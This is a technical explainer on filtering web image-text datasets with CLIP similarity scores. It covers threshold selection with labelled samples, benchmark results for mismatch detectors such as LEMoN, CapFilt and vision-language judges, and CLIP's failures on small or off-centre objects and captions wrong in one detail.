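A threshold of 0.28 is half a standard deviation below the good pairs' mean. About 31% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the filter discards about 1,850 good pairs. The same threshold is 2.6 standard deviations above the bad pairs' mean, so only about 19 bad pairs get through. A threshold of 0.22 discards only about 140 good pairs but lets through about 320 bad ones.

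| Threshold | Good pairs lost | Bad pairs kept | Mismatched share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 37 | 635 | 9.6% |
| 0.22 | 137 | 323 | 5.2% |
| 0.25 | 634 | 91 | 1.7% |
| 0.28 | 1,851 | 19 | 0.4% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If keeping a bad pair is as harmful as losing a good one, the best threshold is about 0.225. If it is ten times as harmful, the best threshold rises only to about 0.256. Among pairs scoring 0.28, good ones outnumber bad ones by about 49 to 1, so a threshold that high makes sense only if keeping one bad pair is as harmful as losing 49 good ones. That would be a bad trade with only 10,000 pairs, but it may be reasonable with billions, when the training run can't use all the good pairs anyway.

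Keeping the top 30% of this pool sets the threshold at about 0.30 and discards half of the good pairs. Suppose instead that 80% of the pool is mismatched, leaving 2,000 good pairs. The top 30% is still 3,000 pairs, so at least 1,000 of them are bad. A threshold of 0.28 would let through about 37 bad pairs and keep nearly 1,400 good ones. Keeping a fixed fraction is therefore risky when the share of mismatched pairs is unknown.

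Real pools are probably harder to separate than the original example, where about 32% of pairs score below 0.193. In CommonPool only 10% do, so the low scores there don't form a large, distinct group of obvious mismatches.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

Different models give different scores to the same pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of which data CLIP filters exclude, reports that the top 30% of CommonPool starts at 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but at 0.243 with ViT-L/14. If a new model scored every pair in the example 0.04 lower, the good pairs would average 0.26. A threshold of 0.28 would then discard about 4,150 of the 6,000 good pairs, even though the new model ranked the pairs in the same order.

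Lowering the threshold to 0.24 would fix the example, but the scores of real models don't differ by a constant amount. According to Gadre and colleagues, the threshold that keeps 90% of CommonPool is 0.193 with ViT-B/32 and 0.129 with ViT-L/14, a difference of 0.064. For the top 1%, the difference is 0.020. A safer method is to score the same sample with both models and choose the threshold on the new model that keeps the same fraction as the old threshold did. The two filters will then keep the same number of pairs, though not all the same ones.

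Scores also vary between datasets. With ViT-B/32, the average is 0.262 for a set of Flickr photographs, 0.281 for captioned images from Reddit, 0.306 for Conceptual 12M and 0.314 for stock photographs from Shutterstock. A threshold of 0.28 is above the average score on Flickr and well below it on Shutterstock. Flickr's average is lower partly because its captions often don't describe the picture, but the wording of correct captions also affects their scores.

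A higher average score doesn't make a dataset better for training either. When Gadre and colleagues trained a separate model on 5 million pairs from each of the four sources, Shutterstock gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy (21.0%) and Conceptual 12M the highest (27.8%).

Similarity thresholds can keep different fractions of two pools even when both come from Common Crawl. LAION-5B's thresholds kept about 12% of its candidates, while a threshold of 0.281 kept 30% of CommonPool. The multilingual scoring model and the earlier cleaning steps may account for some of that gap, but one could not have predicted either fraction from the threshold alone.

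### Setting a threshold with a small labelled sample

Dataset builders can choose a threshold for their own data by having people check a few hundred pairs:

1. Score the whole pool with the model that will do the filtering.
2. Divide the scores into bands and count the pairs in each.
3. Draw the same number of pairs at random from every band, and have people mark each pair as matched or mismatched without seeing its score.
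4. Multiply the mismatched share in each band by the number of pairs in the band. This estimates how many bad pairs the band contains, and the rest are good.
5. Add up the bands to see how many good pairs each possible threshold would lose and how many bad ones it would keep.

For the illustrative pool of 10,000, checking 50 pairs in each of five bands would take 250 judgements. On average, people would find the following:

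| Score | Pairs in the band | Mismatched in a sample of 50 | Estimated bad pairs in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 2,319 | 50 | 2,319 |
| 0.16 to 0.20 | 1,084 | 48 | 1,041 |
| 0.20 to 0.24 | 854 | 29 | 495 |
| 0.24 to 0.28 | 1,576 | 4 | 126 |
| Above 0.28 | 4,167 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows that raising the threshold from 0.24 to 0.28 would discard about 1,450 good pairs to remove about 126 bad ones. Only 50 pairs in that band were checked, so the true mismatched share could be from about 3% to 19%, but even at 19% most of the discarded pairs would be good. Most of the uncertainty is between 0.20 and 0.24, where good and bad pairs are almost evenly mixed, so any further checking should focus on that range. A simple random sample of 250 would include only about 21 pairs from that range and more than 100 from above 0.28, where almost all pairs match.

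*Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a check of this kind for the opposite purpose, finding pairs that definitely did not match. People judged 20 pairs in each of five score bands. None of the pairs below 0.2 matched, so the researchers used 0.2 as their upper limit. The scores were caption similarities, so 0.2 is no guide to a CLIP threshold. With only 20 pairs in the band, finding no matches is also still consistent with a true match rate of up to about 14%.

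An approach that takes less work uses only pairs already known to match. *MultiHaystack* (2026), a test of search across images, videos and documents, found an average score of about 0.74 between questions and their correct images, and kept candidates scoring between 0.64 and 0.84. Known matches can show how many good pairs such a range would discard, but estimating how many bad pairs it would keep requires a sample of mismatches.

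## How accurately the scores find known mismatches

To measure how well a score finds mismatches, researchers need pairs they already know to be matched or mismatched. Checking thousands of web pairs by hand is slow, so most researchers start with captions that people wrote for particular images and create mismatches by moving captions from one image to another.

### Swapping captions on purpose

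A broad comparison of this kind comes from Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMoN*, which introduced a new detector and tested it against existing ones. They used four collections of images with text. Flickr30k and MS-COCO contain everyday photographs with short captions, a third collection pairs film posters with plot outlines, and a fourth pairs chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The test on each collection had four steps:

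1. Choose 40% of the pairs at random.
2. Replace the text of each chosen pair with the text of another pair.
3. Score every pair, without using the record of which texts moved.
4. Compare the scores with that record.

Step 2 determines how hard the test is. In a random swap, the new text can come from any pair, so a photo of a dog on a sofa may get a caption about a kitchen. In a noun swap, the new text must share at least one noun with the old one, so the same photo may get "a dog chasing a ball". In a category swap, the new text comes from an image with the same object category, film genre or disease label.

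Zhang and colleagues report two measures of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random mismatched pair as more suspect than a random matched one. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged pairs that really are mismatched, with recall R, the share of mismatched pairs that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose two mismatched pairs have similarity scores of 0.12 and 0.27, and three matched pairs have 0.25, 0.30 and 0.33. The mismatched pair has the lower score in five of the six possible comparisons between a mismatched pair and a matched one, so the AUROC is 83%. A threshold of 0.28 flags both mismatched pairs and one matched pair. Precision is then 67%, recall is 100% and F1 is 80%.

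Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold and on the share of pairs that are mismatched. If 40% of pairs are mismatched, flagging every pair gives an F1 of 57%, so a detector with that score may be useless.

### Results for plain similarity

Plain CLIP similarity gave the following AUROC figures, in percent. The scoring model was OpenAI's ViT-B/32, except for the X-rays, where Zhang and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million biomedical image-text pairs.

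| Collection | Random swap | Noun swap | Category swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | 99.5 | 94.8 | not tested |
| MS-COCO | 99.5 | 92.1 | 93.8 (same object category) |
| Film posters and plots | 88.1 | 82.8 | 85.1 (same genre) |
| Chest X-rays and reports | 66.8 | not tested | 64.1 (same disease label) |

The paper's main results are 94.8 for Flickr30k, 93.8 for MS-COCO, 85.1 for film posters and 64.1 for X-rays. The Flickr30k result comes from noun swaps and the other three from category swaps, so differences between Flickr30k and the other collections partly reflect the different tests.

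On everyday photographs, CLIP similarity separates random caption swaps from correct pairs almost perfectly. On Flickr30k, it scores a randomly swapped pair above a correct one in about 1 in 200 comparisons. The error rate rises to about 1 in 19 for noun swaps, where the wrong caption shares a noun with the correct one, such as a caption about a different dog.

Detection accuracy depends more on the type of text than on the type of swap. A plot outline often describes things that the poster does not show, and even random swaps of plots are harder to detect than noun swaps in photo captions. On X-rays, the score is only modestly better than guessing, with an F1 of 59.2% compared with 57% from flagging every pair.

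### What swapped captions leave out

Real web data usually contains a smaller share of mismatches than these tests, which lowers a detector's precision. For example, a detector that flags 85% of mismatched pairs and 10% of matched ones would have a precision and F1 of 85% when 40% of pairs are mismatched, close to CLIP's F1 of about 84% on Flickr30k and MS-COCO. If 18% of pairs are mismatched, the rate that Udandarao and colleagues found by hand in Conceptual Captions, precision falls to 65%. At 5%, it falls to 31%, so most flagged pairs are correctly matched. The detector's AUROC is the same in all three cases.

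A swapped caption is a well-written description of another image, whereas bad alt-text may be a file name, a list of keywords or an advertising slogan. Swaps also replace the whole caption, so they rarely produce one that is wrong in only a single detail, such as the colour of a kite. *PC²* (2024), a study of training with mismatched pairs, randomly shuffled up to 60% of the captions in Flickr30k and MS-COCO, but added another benchmark, Noise of Web, to test more realistic errors.

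Some errors recur whenever a particular thing appears in the image. Random swaps can't reproduce this pattern because they scatter errors across a dataset. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) studied recurring errors in captions written by AI models and built a benchmark of 1.7 million pairs for detecting them.

A swapped caption can also be correct by accident. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, gave every MS-COCO image the caption of a similar image. Two annotators then judged 400 of the new pairs mixed with 100 control pairs, without knowing which were which. They agreed that the new caption was wrong in only about 61% of cases, weighted to represent the full set. They also both rejected 3 of 50 original pairs.

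If 39% of the supposed mismatches in a test are actually valid pairs, even a perfect detector can only guess when comparing those pairs with the originals. Its AUROC would be about 0.61 × 100% + 0.39 × 50%, or roughly 80%. Noun and category swaps produce fewer valid pairs, since the new caption doesn't have to come from an especially similar image, but some of their "errors" must be correct captions too.

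One advantage of swapping whole texts over inserting errors into them is that every text is genuine, so reading it alone reveals little about whether it has been moved. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes an early test in which a model detected errors inserted into radiology reports with an F1 of 90.5% without seeing the X-rays.

The clearest comparison of artificial and real errors uses simple labels instead of captions. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP similarity on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs, each with one of 10 or 100 labels, such as "airplane". They compared random wrong labels with mistakes that human labellers had made, with about 40% of labels wrong in both cases. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 97.1% for random errors and 92.2% for human errors. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes to confuse, it was 95.5% for random errors and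 80.8% for human errors.

People tend to confuse things that look alike, which probably explains much of the drop. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tested LEMoN on artificial errors between easily confused classes, and its F1 was lower than on random errors in 10 of 15 settings. Results from random swaps are therefore best read as an upper limit on accuracy for subtler mistakes, though they may be a fair guide to how well the scores detect text unrelated to the image.

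### How LEMoN uses neighbouring pairs

LEMoN, short for Label Error Detection using Multimodal Neighbors, adds evidence from other pairs in the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view". If the captions of similar photographs mention trains, and the photographs with similar captions show planes, the pair is probably mismatched.

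All distances in the method are 1 minus the cosine of two embeddings, so a larger distance means a worse match. To score an image x with caption y, LEMoN works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between x and y. This is plain CLIP similarity turned upside down.
2. Find the k images most similar to x, and measure how far y is from their captions.
3. Find the k captions most similar to y, and measure how far x is from their images.
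4. Add the three results, with weights on the second and third.

The full score is

s = d(x, y) + βA + γB

A = (1/k) Σⱼ d(y, yⱼ) · exp(−τ₁ d(x, xⱼ)) · exp(−τ₂ d(xⱼ, yⱼ))

B = (1/k) Σⱼ d(x, xⱼ) · exp(−τ₁ d(y, yⱼ)) · exp(−τ₂ d(xⱼ, yⱼ))

The sum in A runs over the k pairs (xⱼ, yⱼ) whose images are most similar to x, and the sum in B over the k pairs whose captions are most similar to y. The numbers β and γ set how much the neighbours count. The τ₁ factor gives less weight to less similar neighbours, and the τ₂ factor gives less weight to neighbours whose own image and caption match poorly, since those pairs may themselves be errors.

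Zhang and colleagues suggest default values of k = 30, β = γ = 5, τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 5. With these values, a neighbouring pair with a cosine of 0.30 counts about twice as much as one with a cosine of 0.15.

Suppose CLIP gives the train photograph a cosine of 0.27 with both the plane caption and a correct caption. Captions of similar images are on average 0.40 from the plane caption and 0.15 from the correct one. Images with similar captions are 0.45 from the photograph for the plane caption and 0.20 for the correct one. If every neighbour is 0.2 away and has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption, the scores are:

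| Part of the score | Correct caption | Plane caption |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between image and caption | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Captions of similar images (5A) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Images with similar captions (5B) | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The neighbours break the tie.

### When the neighbours help

Zhang and colleagues tested LEMoN with the default values and with values tuned on labelled examples. The table compares AUROC on the swaps used for the headline figures and includes CapFilt, the trained filter from *BLIP*.

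| Collection and swap | Plain similarity | LEMoN, default | LEMoN, tuned | CapFilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, noun | 94.8 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 98.6 |
| MS-COCO, category | 93.8 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 99.3 |
| Film posters, category | 85.1 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Chest X-rays, category | 64.1 | 66.3 | 70.4 | 49.7 |

Tuned LEMoN had a higher AUROC than plain similarity by 6.3 points on X-rays, 1.8 on MS-COCO and 0.9 on film posters. On Flickr30k, the two did equally well, within the variation between runs. With the default values, LEMoN did worse than plain similarity on three of the four collections.

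The method's advantage on captions therefore depends on having labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 to 500 were enough for tuning, but those examples contained the same type of swap as the test. Someone cleaning a web crawl doesn't know in advance what types of errors it contains.

Plain similarity detects random swaps of ordinary photo captions almost perfectly. Tuned LEMoN scored 99.5% on Flickr30k, the same as plain similarity, and 99.6% on MS-COCO, 0.1 points above plain similarity.

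For captions, comparing the image directly with its text provides most of the signal. On MS-COCO, this similarity alone gave an AUROC of 93.8%. The captions of similar images gave 76.3%, the images with similar captions gave 75.9%, and the two together gave 86.1%. Neighbours are far more informative when the texts are simple labels, because thousands of images share the same label. On the human labelling errors in CIFAR-100, tuned LEMoN raised AUROC from 80.8% to 90.8%.

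LEMoN is moderately slower than plain similarity, taking about 19 milliseconds per pair instead of 12 on MS-COCO and 36 instead of 10 on Flickr30k. Better detection doesn't guarantee a better trained model. When Zhang and colleagues retrained captioning models on the filtered data, the two methods gave similar results.

### Why neighbours carry information

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the neighbour terms do better than guessing. The proof covers a simpler version of B that omits the τ weights and takes the average distance from an image to the images with similar captions. The same argument works for A with images and captions exchanged.

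For a correct pair, some of the neighbouring captions are paraphrases, and their images should be close to x because they show the same thing. For a mismatched pair, the neighbours share the meaning of the wrong caption, so none of their images should resemble x. The average distance is therefore larger for the mismatched pair.

Let z be the average share of neighbouring captions that are true paraphrases, and p the share of neighbouring pairs that are themselves mismatched. Distances to unrelated images have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and distances to images with the same meaning have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. With q = z(1 − p), the share of neighbours that actually help, the theorem gives

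AUROC = Φ( q(μ₁ − μ₂) / σ )

σ² = [ qσ₂² + (2 − q)σ₁² ] / k + v(1 − p)²(μ₁ − μ₂)²

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, and v is the variance of the paraphrase share across captions. The result is above 50% whenever some neighbours are paraphrases, not all neighbours are mismatched, and images with the same meaning are closer together on average than unrelated ones.

For example, when k = 30, p = 0.4, μ₁ − μ₂ = 0.2, v = 0 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the AUROC is 99% if half of the neighbouring captions are paraphrases, but 68% if only a tenth are. The weaker results on captions fit this pattern, since a detailed caption may have no real paraphrase in the dataset, while a label such as "airplane" has many exact matches.

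The theorem assumes that distances are independent and follow bell curves. Zhang and colleagues checked the bell-curve assumption with a standard test, which distances between CIFAR images passed. They also had a language model write 50 paraphrases of each of 20 Flickr30k captions. Distances to the paraphrases passed the test for 8 of the 20 captions, and distances to unrelated captions passed for 16.

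A more serious limit is the assumption that a mismatched caption's paraphrases never fit the image's meaning. This is reasonable when the caption is unrelated to the image, but it fails when the caption is only partly wrong. Suppose a photo of two children flying a red kite is captioned "two children flying a blue kite on a beach". Other images with that caption would look very much like the photo, so these neighbours would make the wrong caption look right. The theorem also covers only the neighbour term, so it doesn't show that adding the term to CLIP similarity improves detection.

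### A trained classifier, and the wrong training domain

CapFilt learned from examples to tell good captions from bad ones. The version Zhang and colleagues tested had trained on clean MS-COCO captions and noisy model-generated ones. It was close to perfect on photographs, with an AUROC of 99.3% on MS-COCO and 98.6% on Flickr30k. Its advantage on MS-COCO is partly unfair because the test captions come from the same collection as its training captions. Zhang and colleagues treat CapFilt as a best case for natural photographs. The Flickr30k result is more impressive because CapFilt had not trained on that collection's captions, though they are similar in style.

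CapFilt's accuracy did not carry over to other material. On film posters, it scored slightly lower than plain similarity. On X-rays, its AUROC was 49.7%, no better than guessing, and rose only to 50.6% when the swapped report came from a random patient. Its F1 of 57.0% on X-rays is what flagging every pair would give.

The scoring model used for plain similarity has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues repeated the X-ray test with two models trained on the X-ray collection itself. They trained one from scratch on the collection's training set after swapping 40% of the reports. The other was CheXzero, an existing model trained on the original reports. The table gives AUROC for category swaps.

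| Scoring model | Training data | Plain similarity | LEMoN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 15 million varied biomedical pairs | 64.1 | 70.4 |
| CLIP trained from scratch | The X-ray collection, 40% swapped | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| CheXzero | The X-ray collection, original reports | 88.4 | 88.5 |

Changing the scoring model improved plain similarity by as much as 24 points, about four times the largest gain from adding LEMoN's neighbours. With CheXzero, the neighbours added almost nothing. Similarity scores can therefore work on X-ray reports, and much of BiomedCLIP's poor result comes from its training data.

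The model trained with 40% of its reports swapped beat BiomedCLIP, which was trained on millions of pairs covering many kinds of biomedical image. This is probably because the first model's training data was more relevant, with nearly 369,000 chest X-rays and reports written in the right style. The swapped reports probably did limited damage because their errors had no consistent pattern.

This suggests that someone with a large but dirty specialist collection could train a CLIP model on it and use the model to find the errors. However, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test pairs, whereas cleaning a dataset would mean scoring the same pairs the model had trained on. The model may have memorised some of the mismatched pairs, which would raise their similarity scores.

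### Checking the most suspect pairs by hand

To see whether the methods find real errors, Zhang and colleagues also ran them on four datasets without adding noise. They took the 200 pairs that each method ranked most suspect among each dataset's validation and test images. A person then judged whether each pair was mislabelled, without knowing which method had selected it. LEMoN used settings tuned earlier on artificial errors.

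| Dataset | Really mislabelled, plain similarity | Really mislabelled, LEMoN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Flickr30k | 32.5% | 41.0% |
| MS-COCO | 19.5% | 25.5% |

LEMoN found more errors in all four datasets, including Flickr30k, where it had no advantage on artificial swaps. The differences for the two caption collections could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about six or seven points, but the consistent lead across datasets makes a real advantage more likely.

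Plain similarity had an AUROC above 92% on every type of swap in MS-COCO, but four out of five of the real pairs it ranked most suspect were correctly matched. This is probably because people wrote these captions for their images, so there were few errors to find. A web crawl has many more bad pairs, so its lowest-scoring pairs should mostly be real mismatches. In a fairly clean dataset, low scores are better used to choose pairs for human review than to delete them automatically, as Zhang and colleagues also recommend.

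### Asking a vision-language model

Models that can answer questions about pictures can also be used to detect mismatches. Zhang and colleagues asked one such model, LLaVA, whether each caption was correct. Its AUROC on the MS-COCO category swaps was only 80.3%, well below that of plain similarity. A more elaborate method, VDC, uses a language model to write several questions about the caption, a second model to answer them from the image, and a language model to judge the answers. VDC reached 94.1%, about the same as plain similarity, but it took around 4.5 seconds per pair, so a billion pairs would take more than 140 years on one processor.

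A later test showed a clearer benefit. In *VL-Dedup*, which describes a system for removing duplicates from image-text datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced some MS-COCO captions with captions from other images. Each test item was two image-text pairs that the system had grouped as showing the same thing. A detector flagged the item if the lower of the two scores was below a threshold chosen on separate data. There were 372 items with a swapped caption and 8,696 without one.

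| Score | Swaps missed | Good items flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 48 | 38 | 88.3% |
| Vision-language model's probability of "yes" | 32 | 22 | 92.6% |
| Both combined | 25 | 17 | 94.3% |

The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, newer than the LLaVA version that Zhang and colleagues used. The score was its probability of answering "yes" relative to "no" when asked whether the caption correctly described the image. This took about 0.07 seconds of processor time per pair, far less than VDC. Averaging the two scores' rankings beat either one alone, so they evidently make somewhat different mistakes. The F1 figures are not comparable with those from LEMoN's tests, where the share of mismatches was about ten times higher.

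The form of the question also mattered. When the same model judged both image-text pairs in one prompt, it flagged 314 good items and its F1 fell to 65.5%. Some of the flagged items had real mistakes in their original MS-COCO captions that the combined score had missed. Liu and colleagues had two AI models audit 59 of the flagged items and 60 similar unflagged items. Both auditors found a wrong caption in 34% of the flagged items and 8% of the unflagged items. Of the 22 captions that both rejected in the flagged group, 17 named a wrong object and 10 gave a wrong location.

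## Small objects, off-centre objects and wrong details

Most tests in the previous section swapped whole captions, and CLIP scores caught nearly all random swaps of photo captions. The scores do much worse when a match depends on a small part of the image or a single word of the text. A correct caption about a small object can score too low, and a caption with one wrong detail can score as high as a correct one.

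### How one embedding loses small things

*CAPE* (2025), a paper on a system for working out what a person is pointing at, defines a small object as one that covers less than 0.48% of the image. In a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 0.48% is a square about 69 pixels wide, enough for a person to recognise a bird or a road sign. CLIP's ViT-B/32 shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, so an object of that size is left with about 240 pixels in total.

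The encoder then cuts the image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and turns each patch into one list of numbers. A patch has 1,024 pixels, so the object fills about a quarter of one, and the rest is background. ViT-L/14 has patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so the same object would fill slightly more than one. In the version of ViT-L/14 that takes images 336 pixels wide, it would fill nearly three.

Finally, the encoder pools the patches into a single embedding. Most CLIP models do this with the class token, an extra position in the network that collects a weighted mix of information from all the patches. If every patch had the same weight, an object inside one patch of ViT-B/32 could contribute at most about 2% of the mix. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) measured the weights on computer-generated scenes and found that larger objects received more weight in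 total.

Training does little to make the image encoder preserve small objects. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that a caption usually mentions only the most prominent parts of an image. The image encoder doesn't receive the caption as input, so it can't adjust its output when a caption happens to mention a bird on the roof. The best it can do is encode what captions usually mention.

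### Object size and the number of objects

Abbasi and colleagues tested which objects dominate an embedding by comparing MS-COCO photographs with the names of four objects in each one. With OpenAI's CLIP, the name of the largest object was the closest match in 51% of cases. The names of the three smaller objects were the closest match in 25%, 14% and 10%.

In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) tested how object size affects CLIPScore, which is the cosine multiplied by 2.5. They chose one small and one large object from each of 24,610 MS-COCO images and wrote a true caption for each object, such as "There is a knife" and "There is a pizza". Captions naming the small object averaged 0.396, compared with 0.434 for the large object.

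Ahmadi and Agrawal rescaled the scores in each experiment so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, so those averages are not cosines. If the original cosines covered a range of 0.4, like the ones Hessel and colleagues plotted, the difference of 0.038 would be about 0.015 in cosine. The real range was probably narrower, which would make the difference smaller. The experiment also did not control for how noticeable the objects were, so size may not explain the whole difference.

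Captions that named more objects scored higher. For 19,412 images, Ahmadi and Agrawal wrote true captions naming one, two or three randomly chosen objects, and their average scores were 0.449, 0.512 and 0.561. A filter based on such scores therefore favours captions that name several objects over equally correct captions that name one.

Crowded images cause a related problem. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that an MS-COCO image's average similarity to the names of its labelled objects fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the names were no closer to the photograph than to images of random noise. A short caption about one item on a crowded market stall may therefore score poorly even if the item isn't especially small.

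In *DetailCLIP*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of size more directly by using CLIP to search for objects by name in LVIS, a collection of photographs with labels for more than a thousand kinds of object, many of them small. They scored the searches with what they call Recall@1. If 50 photographs contain a bicycle, Recall@1 is the share of those 50 that appear among the 50 highest-scoring photographs. They then repeated the test on photographs whose largest labelled object was below a given size.

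| Largest object covers at most | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the image | 8.63% | 18.60% |
| 32% | 7.52% | 17.45% |
| 10% | 5.75% | 14.66% |
| 3.2% | 4.92% | 12.16% |
| 1% | 3.98% | 11.48% |

Recall@1 fell by more than half. All the figures are low partly because LVIS has many missing labels, so a photograph that contains an unlabelled bicycle can count as an error. The rows also cover different photographs, and a scene with only small objects may be harder for other reasons, such as clutter.

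Size and prominence are hard to separate in ordinary photographs. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) listed the ten kinds of object that CLIP recognised best and the ten it recognised worst. Those it recognised worst were inconspicuous or usually appeared alongside something more noticeable.

### Objects away from the centre

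An object's position also matters, because standard preprocessing shrinks the image until its shorter side is 224 pixels and then keeps only the central square. A photograph 1.5 times as wide as it is tall loses a sixth of its width on each side, so a correct caption about a boat at the far left may describe something the encoder never receives.

Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* that position also affects objects that survive the crop. They built a set of test images called GRID, each showing one small picture of an object on a textured background. The picture is always the same size and appears either in the middle of a seven-by-seven grid or somewhere in its outer ring. They took the base pictures from three collections, using ten kinds of object from each.

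They also used 418 photographs from What'sUp, a collection in which one object is on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The model had to choose the best of four descriptions: the object alone, the furniture alone, both together (the correct answer), or something unrelated. Photographs with the object on the furniture counted as central because the object was usually near the middle of the picture. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GRID averaged over the three collections at its smallest object size.

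| Model | What'sUp, central | What'sUp, off-centre | GRID, central | GRID, off-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 35.2 | 31.4 |

GRID is the cleaner test because it holds object size fixed and each image contains only one object. Its gaps are only two to five points, but that is still a noticeable share of the models' accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing among ten kinds of object in such tiny pictures. The gaps on What'sUp are far larger, but the object's size and surroundings also vary there, and the photographs include a piece of furniture that competes with the object for weight in the embedding.

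On off-centre photographs from What'sUp, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. In an example from Chew and colleagues, moving a pot away from the centre made "a chair" score higher than "a pot and a chair". This seems to contradict Ahmadi and Agrawal's finding that naming more objects raises the score. The likely explanation is that they chose objects at random, so a longer list was more likely to include the most prominent one. When a caption already names the most prominent object, adding one that CLIP barely detects can lower the score.

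Chew and colleagues trace much of CLIP's bias against off-centre objects to pooling. They broke down CLIP's embedding of a photograph into a weighted list of words. "Dog" was near the top of the list when a dog was in the middle of the picture, but dropped out of the top when the dog was at the edge. Other parts of the network still gave weight to off-centre objects, so the encoder had detected them but lost them when it formed the final embedding.

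A small change to the pooling step recovers some of this information. In the last layer, part of the class token's attention weight falls on the token itself. Chew and colleagues redistributed all of that weight among the patches, without retraining. Off-centre accuracy on What'sUp rose from 31.9% to 49.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but only from 76.7% to 77.3% for ViT-L/14. On GRID, the change made a difference of at most 1.4 points. Drawing red boxes around detected objects was less reliable and cut ViT-B/32's off-centre accuracy on What'sUp to 21.8%.

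Smaller patches or a higher image resolution also seem to reduce the effect of position, according to *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025). The paper found a comparatively strong bias in ViT-B/32, the model LAION used to filter its English pairs. Higher resolution alone doesn't remove the effect, though. A version of SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP, takes images 512 pixels wide but still fell from 97.1% to 69.6% on What'sUp when the object was off-centre.

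### Captions wrong in one detail

Ahmadi and Agrawal also tested captions that were mostly right. They took questions about photographs that an AI model had answered wrongly, and used a language model to turn each question into two statements, one with the wrong answer and one with the right one. For a photograph of a person in yellow trousers near a red car, the wrong statement might be that the trousers are red.

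CLIPScore failed to rank the right statement higher in 46.3% of 38,383 cases, while random guessing would fail in 50%. The majority vote of five human judges failed in 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 cases. An expert checked 100 supposedly wrong answers and found that 10 were correct. If 10% of all test items are faulty in this way and CLIPScore performs at chance on them, its failure rate on the rest is about 46%.

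The score detects some kinds of error better than others. For statements about which sport or animal was in the picture, right answers averaged about 0.10 higher than wrong ones on the rescaled measure. For colours the difference was only 0.012, and for counts the wrong answers averaged slightly higher. These averages compare different photographs, so they are a rough guide.

A nonsensical caption can also score highly if it names something visible. In 23,841 statements about things such as colours, times and brands, Ahmadi and Agrawal replaced the right answer with an object from the image, producing captions like "The color of the grass is giraffe". These captions averaged 0.526, higher than the 0.501 for the correct ones. Captions with plausible wrong answers averaged 0.474, and those with random answers averaged 0.458.

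Extra details can cause the same kind of error. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, added one plausible but false detail to short correct descriptions and checked the test cases by hand. For a picture of a dog with no skateboard, for example, "a dog on a skateboard" should score lower than "a dog". On MS-COCO, CLIP gave the correct shorter description the higher score in 34.0% of cases, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 40.2% when the false detail was an object and 27.8% when it was a relation between objects. On Conceptual Captions, whose texts come from the web, CLIP scored the correct description higher in 36.1% of cases overall.

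These errors are a serious problem for a filter because adding a false detail usually raised the score. A web caption that correctly mentions a dog but adds a skateboard that isn't in the image is therefore more likely to pass than one that just says "a dog".

The score depends mostly on the main subject. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) found that changing the main label in a description moved the similarity about 25 times as much as changing the descriptive details attached to it.

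Details late in a caption affect the similarity score less. Abbasi and colleagues embedded captions that listed four objects and checked which object's own caption had the closest embedding. With OpenAI's CLIP, the first object's caption was closest in 50% of cases and the fourth's in 7%. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that adding copies of the sentence "This is a photo." before captions made CLIP match them to their images less accurately, even though the text still fitted within the model's length limit. Similarity scores are therefore especially likely to miss an error at the end of a long product description.

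### Negation and word order

Ahmadi and Agrawal tested negation by turning yes-or-no questions into statements and then reversing the answers. They tested word order by shuffling the words of correct statements.

| Wrong version | Comparisons | Correct version not ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 38,383 | 46.3% |
| Reversed by negation | 80,530 | 41.4% |
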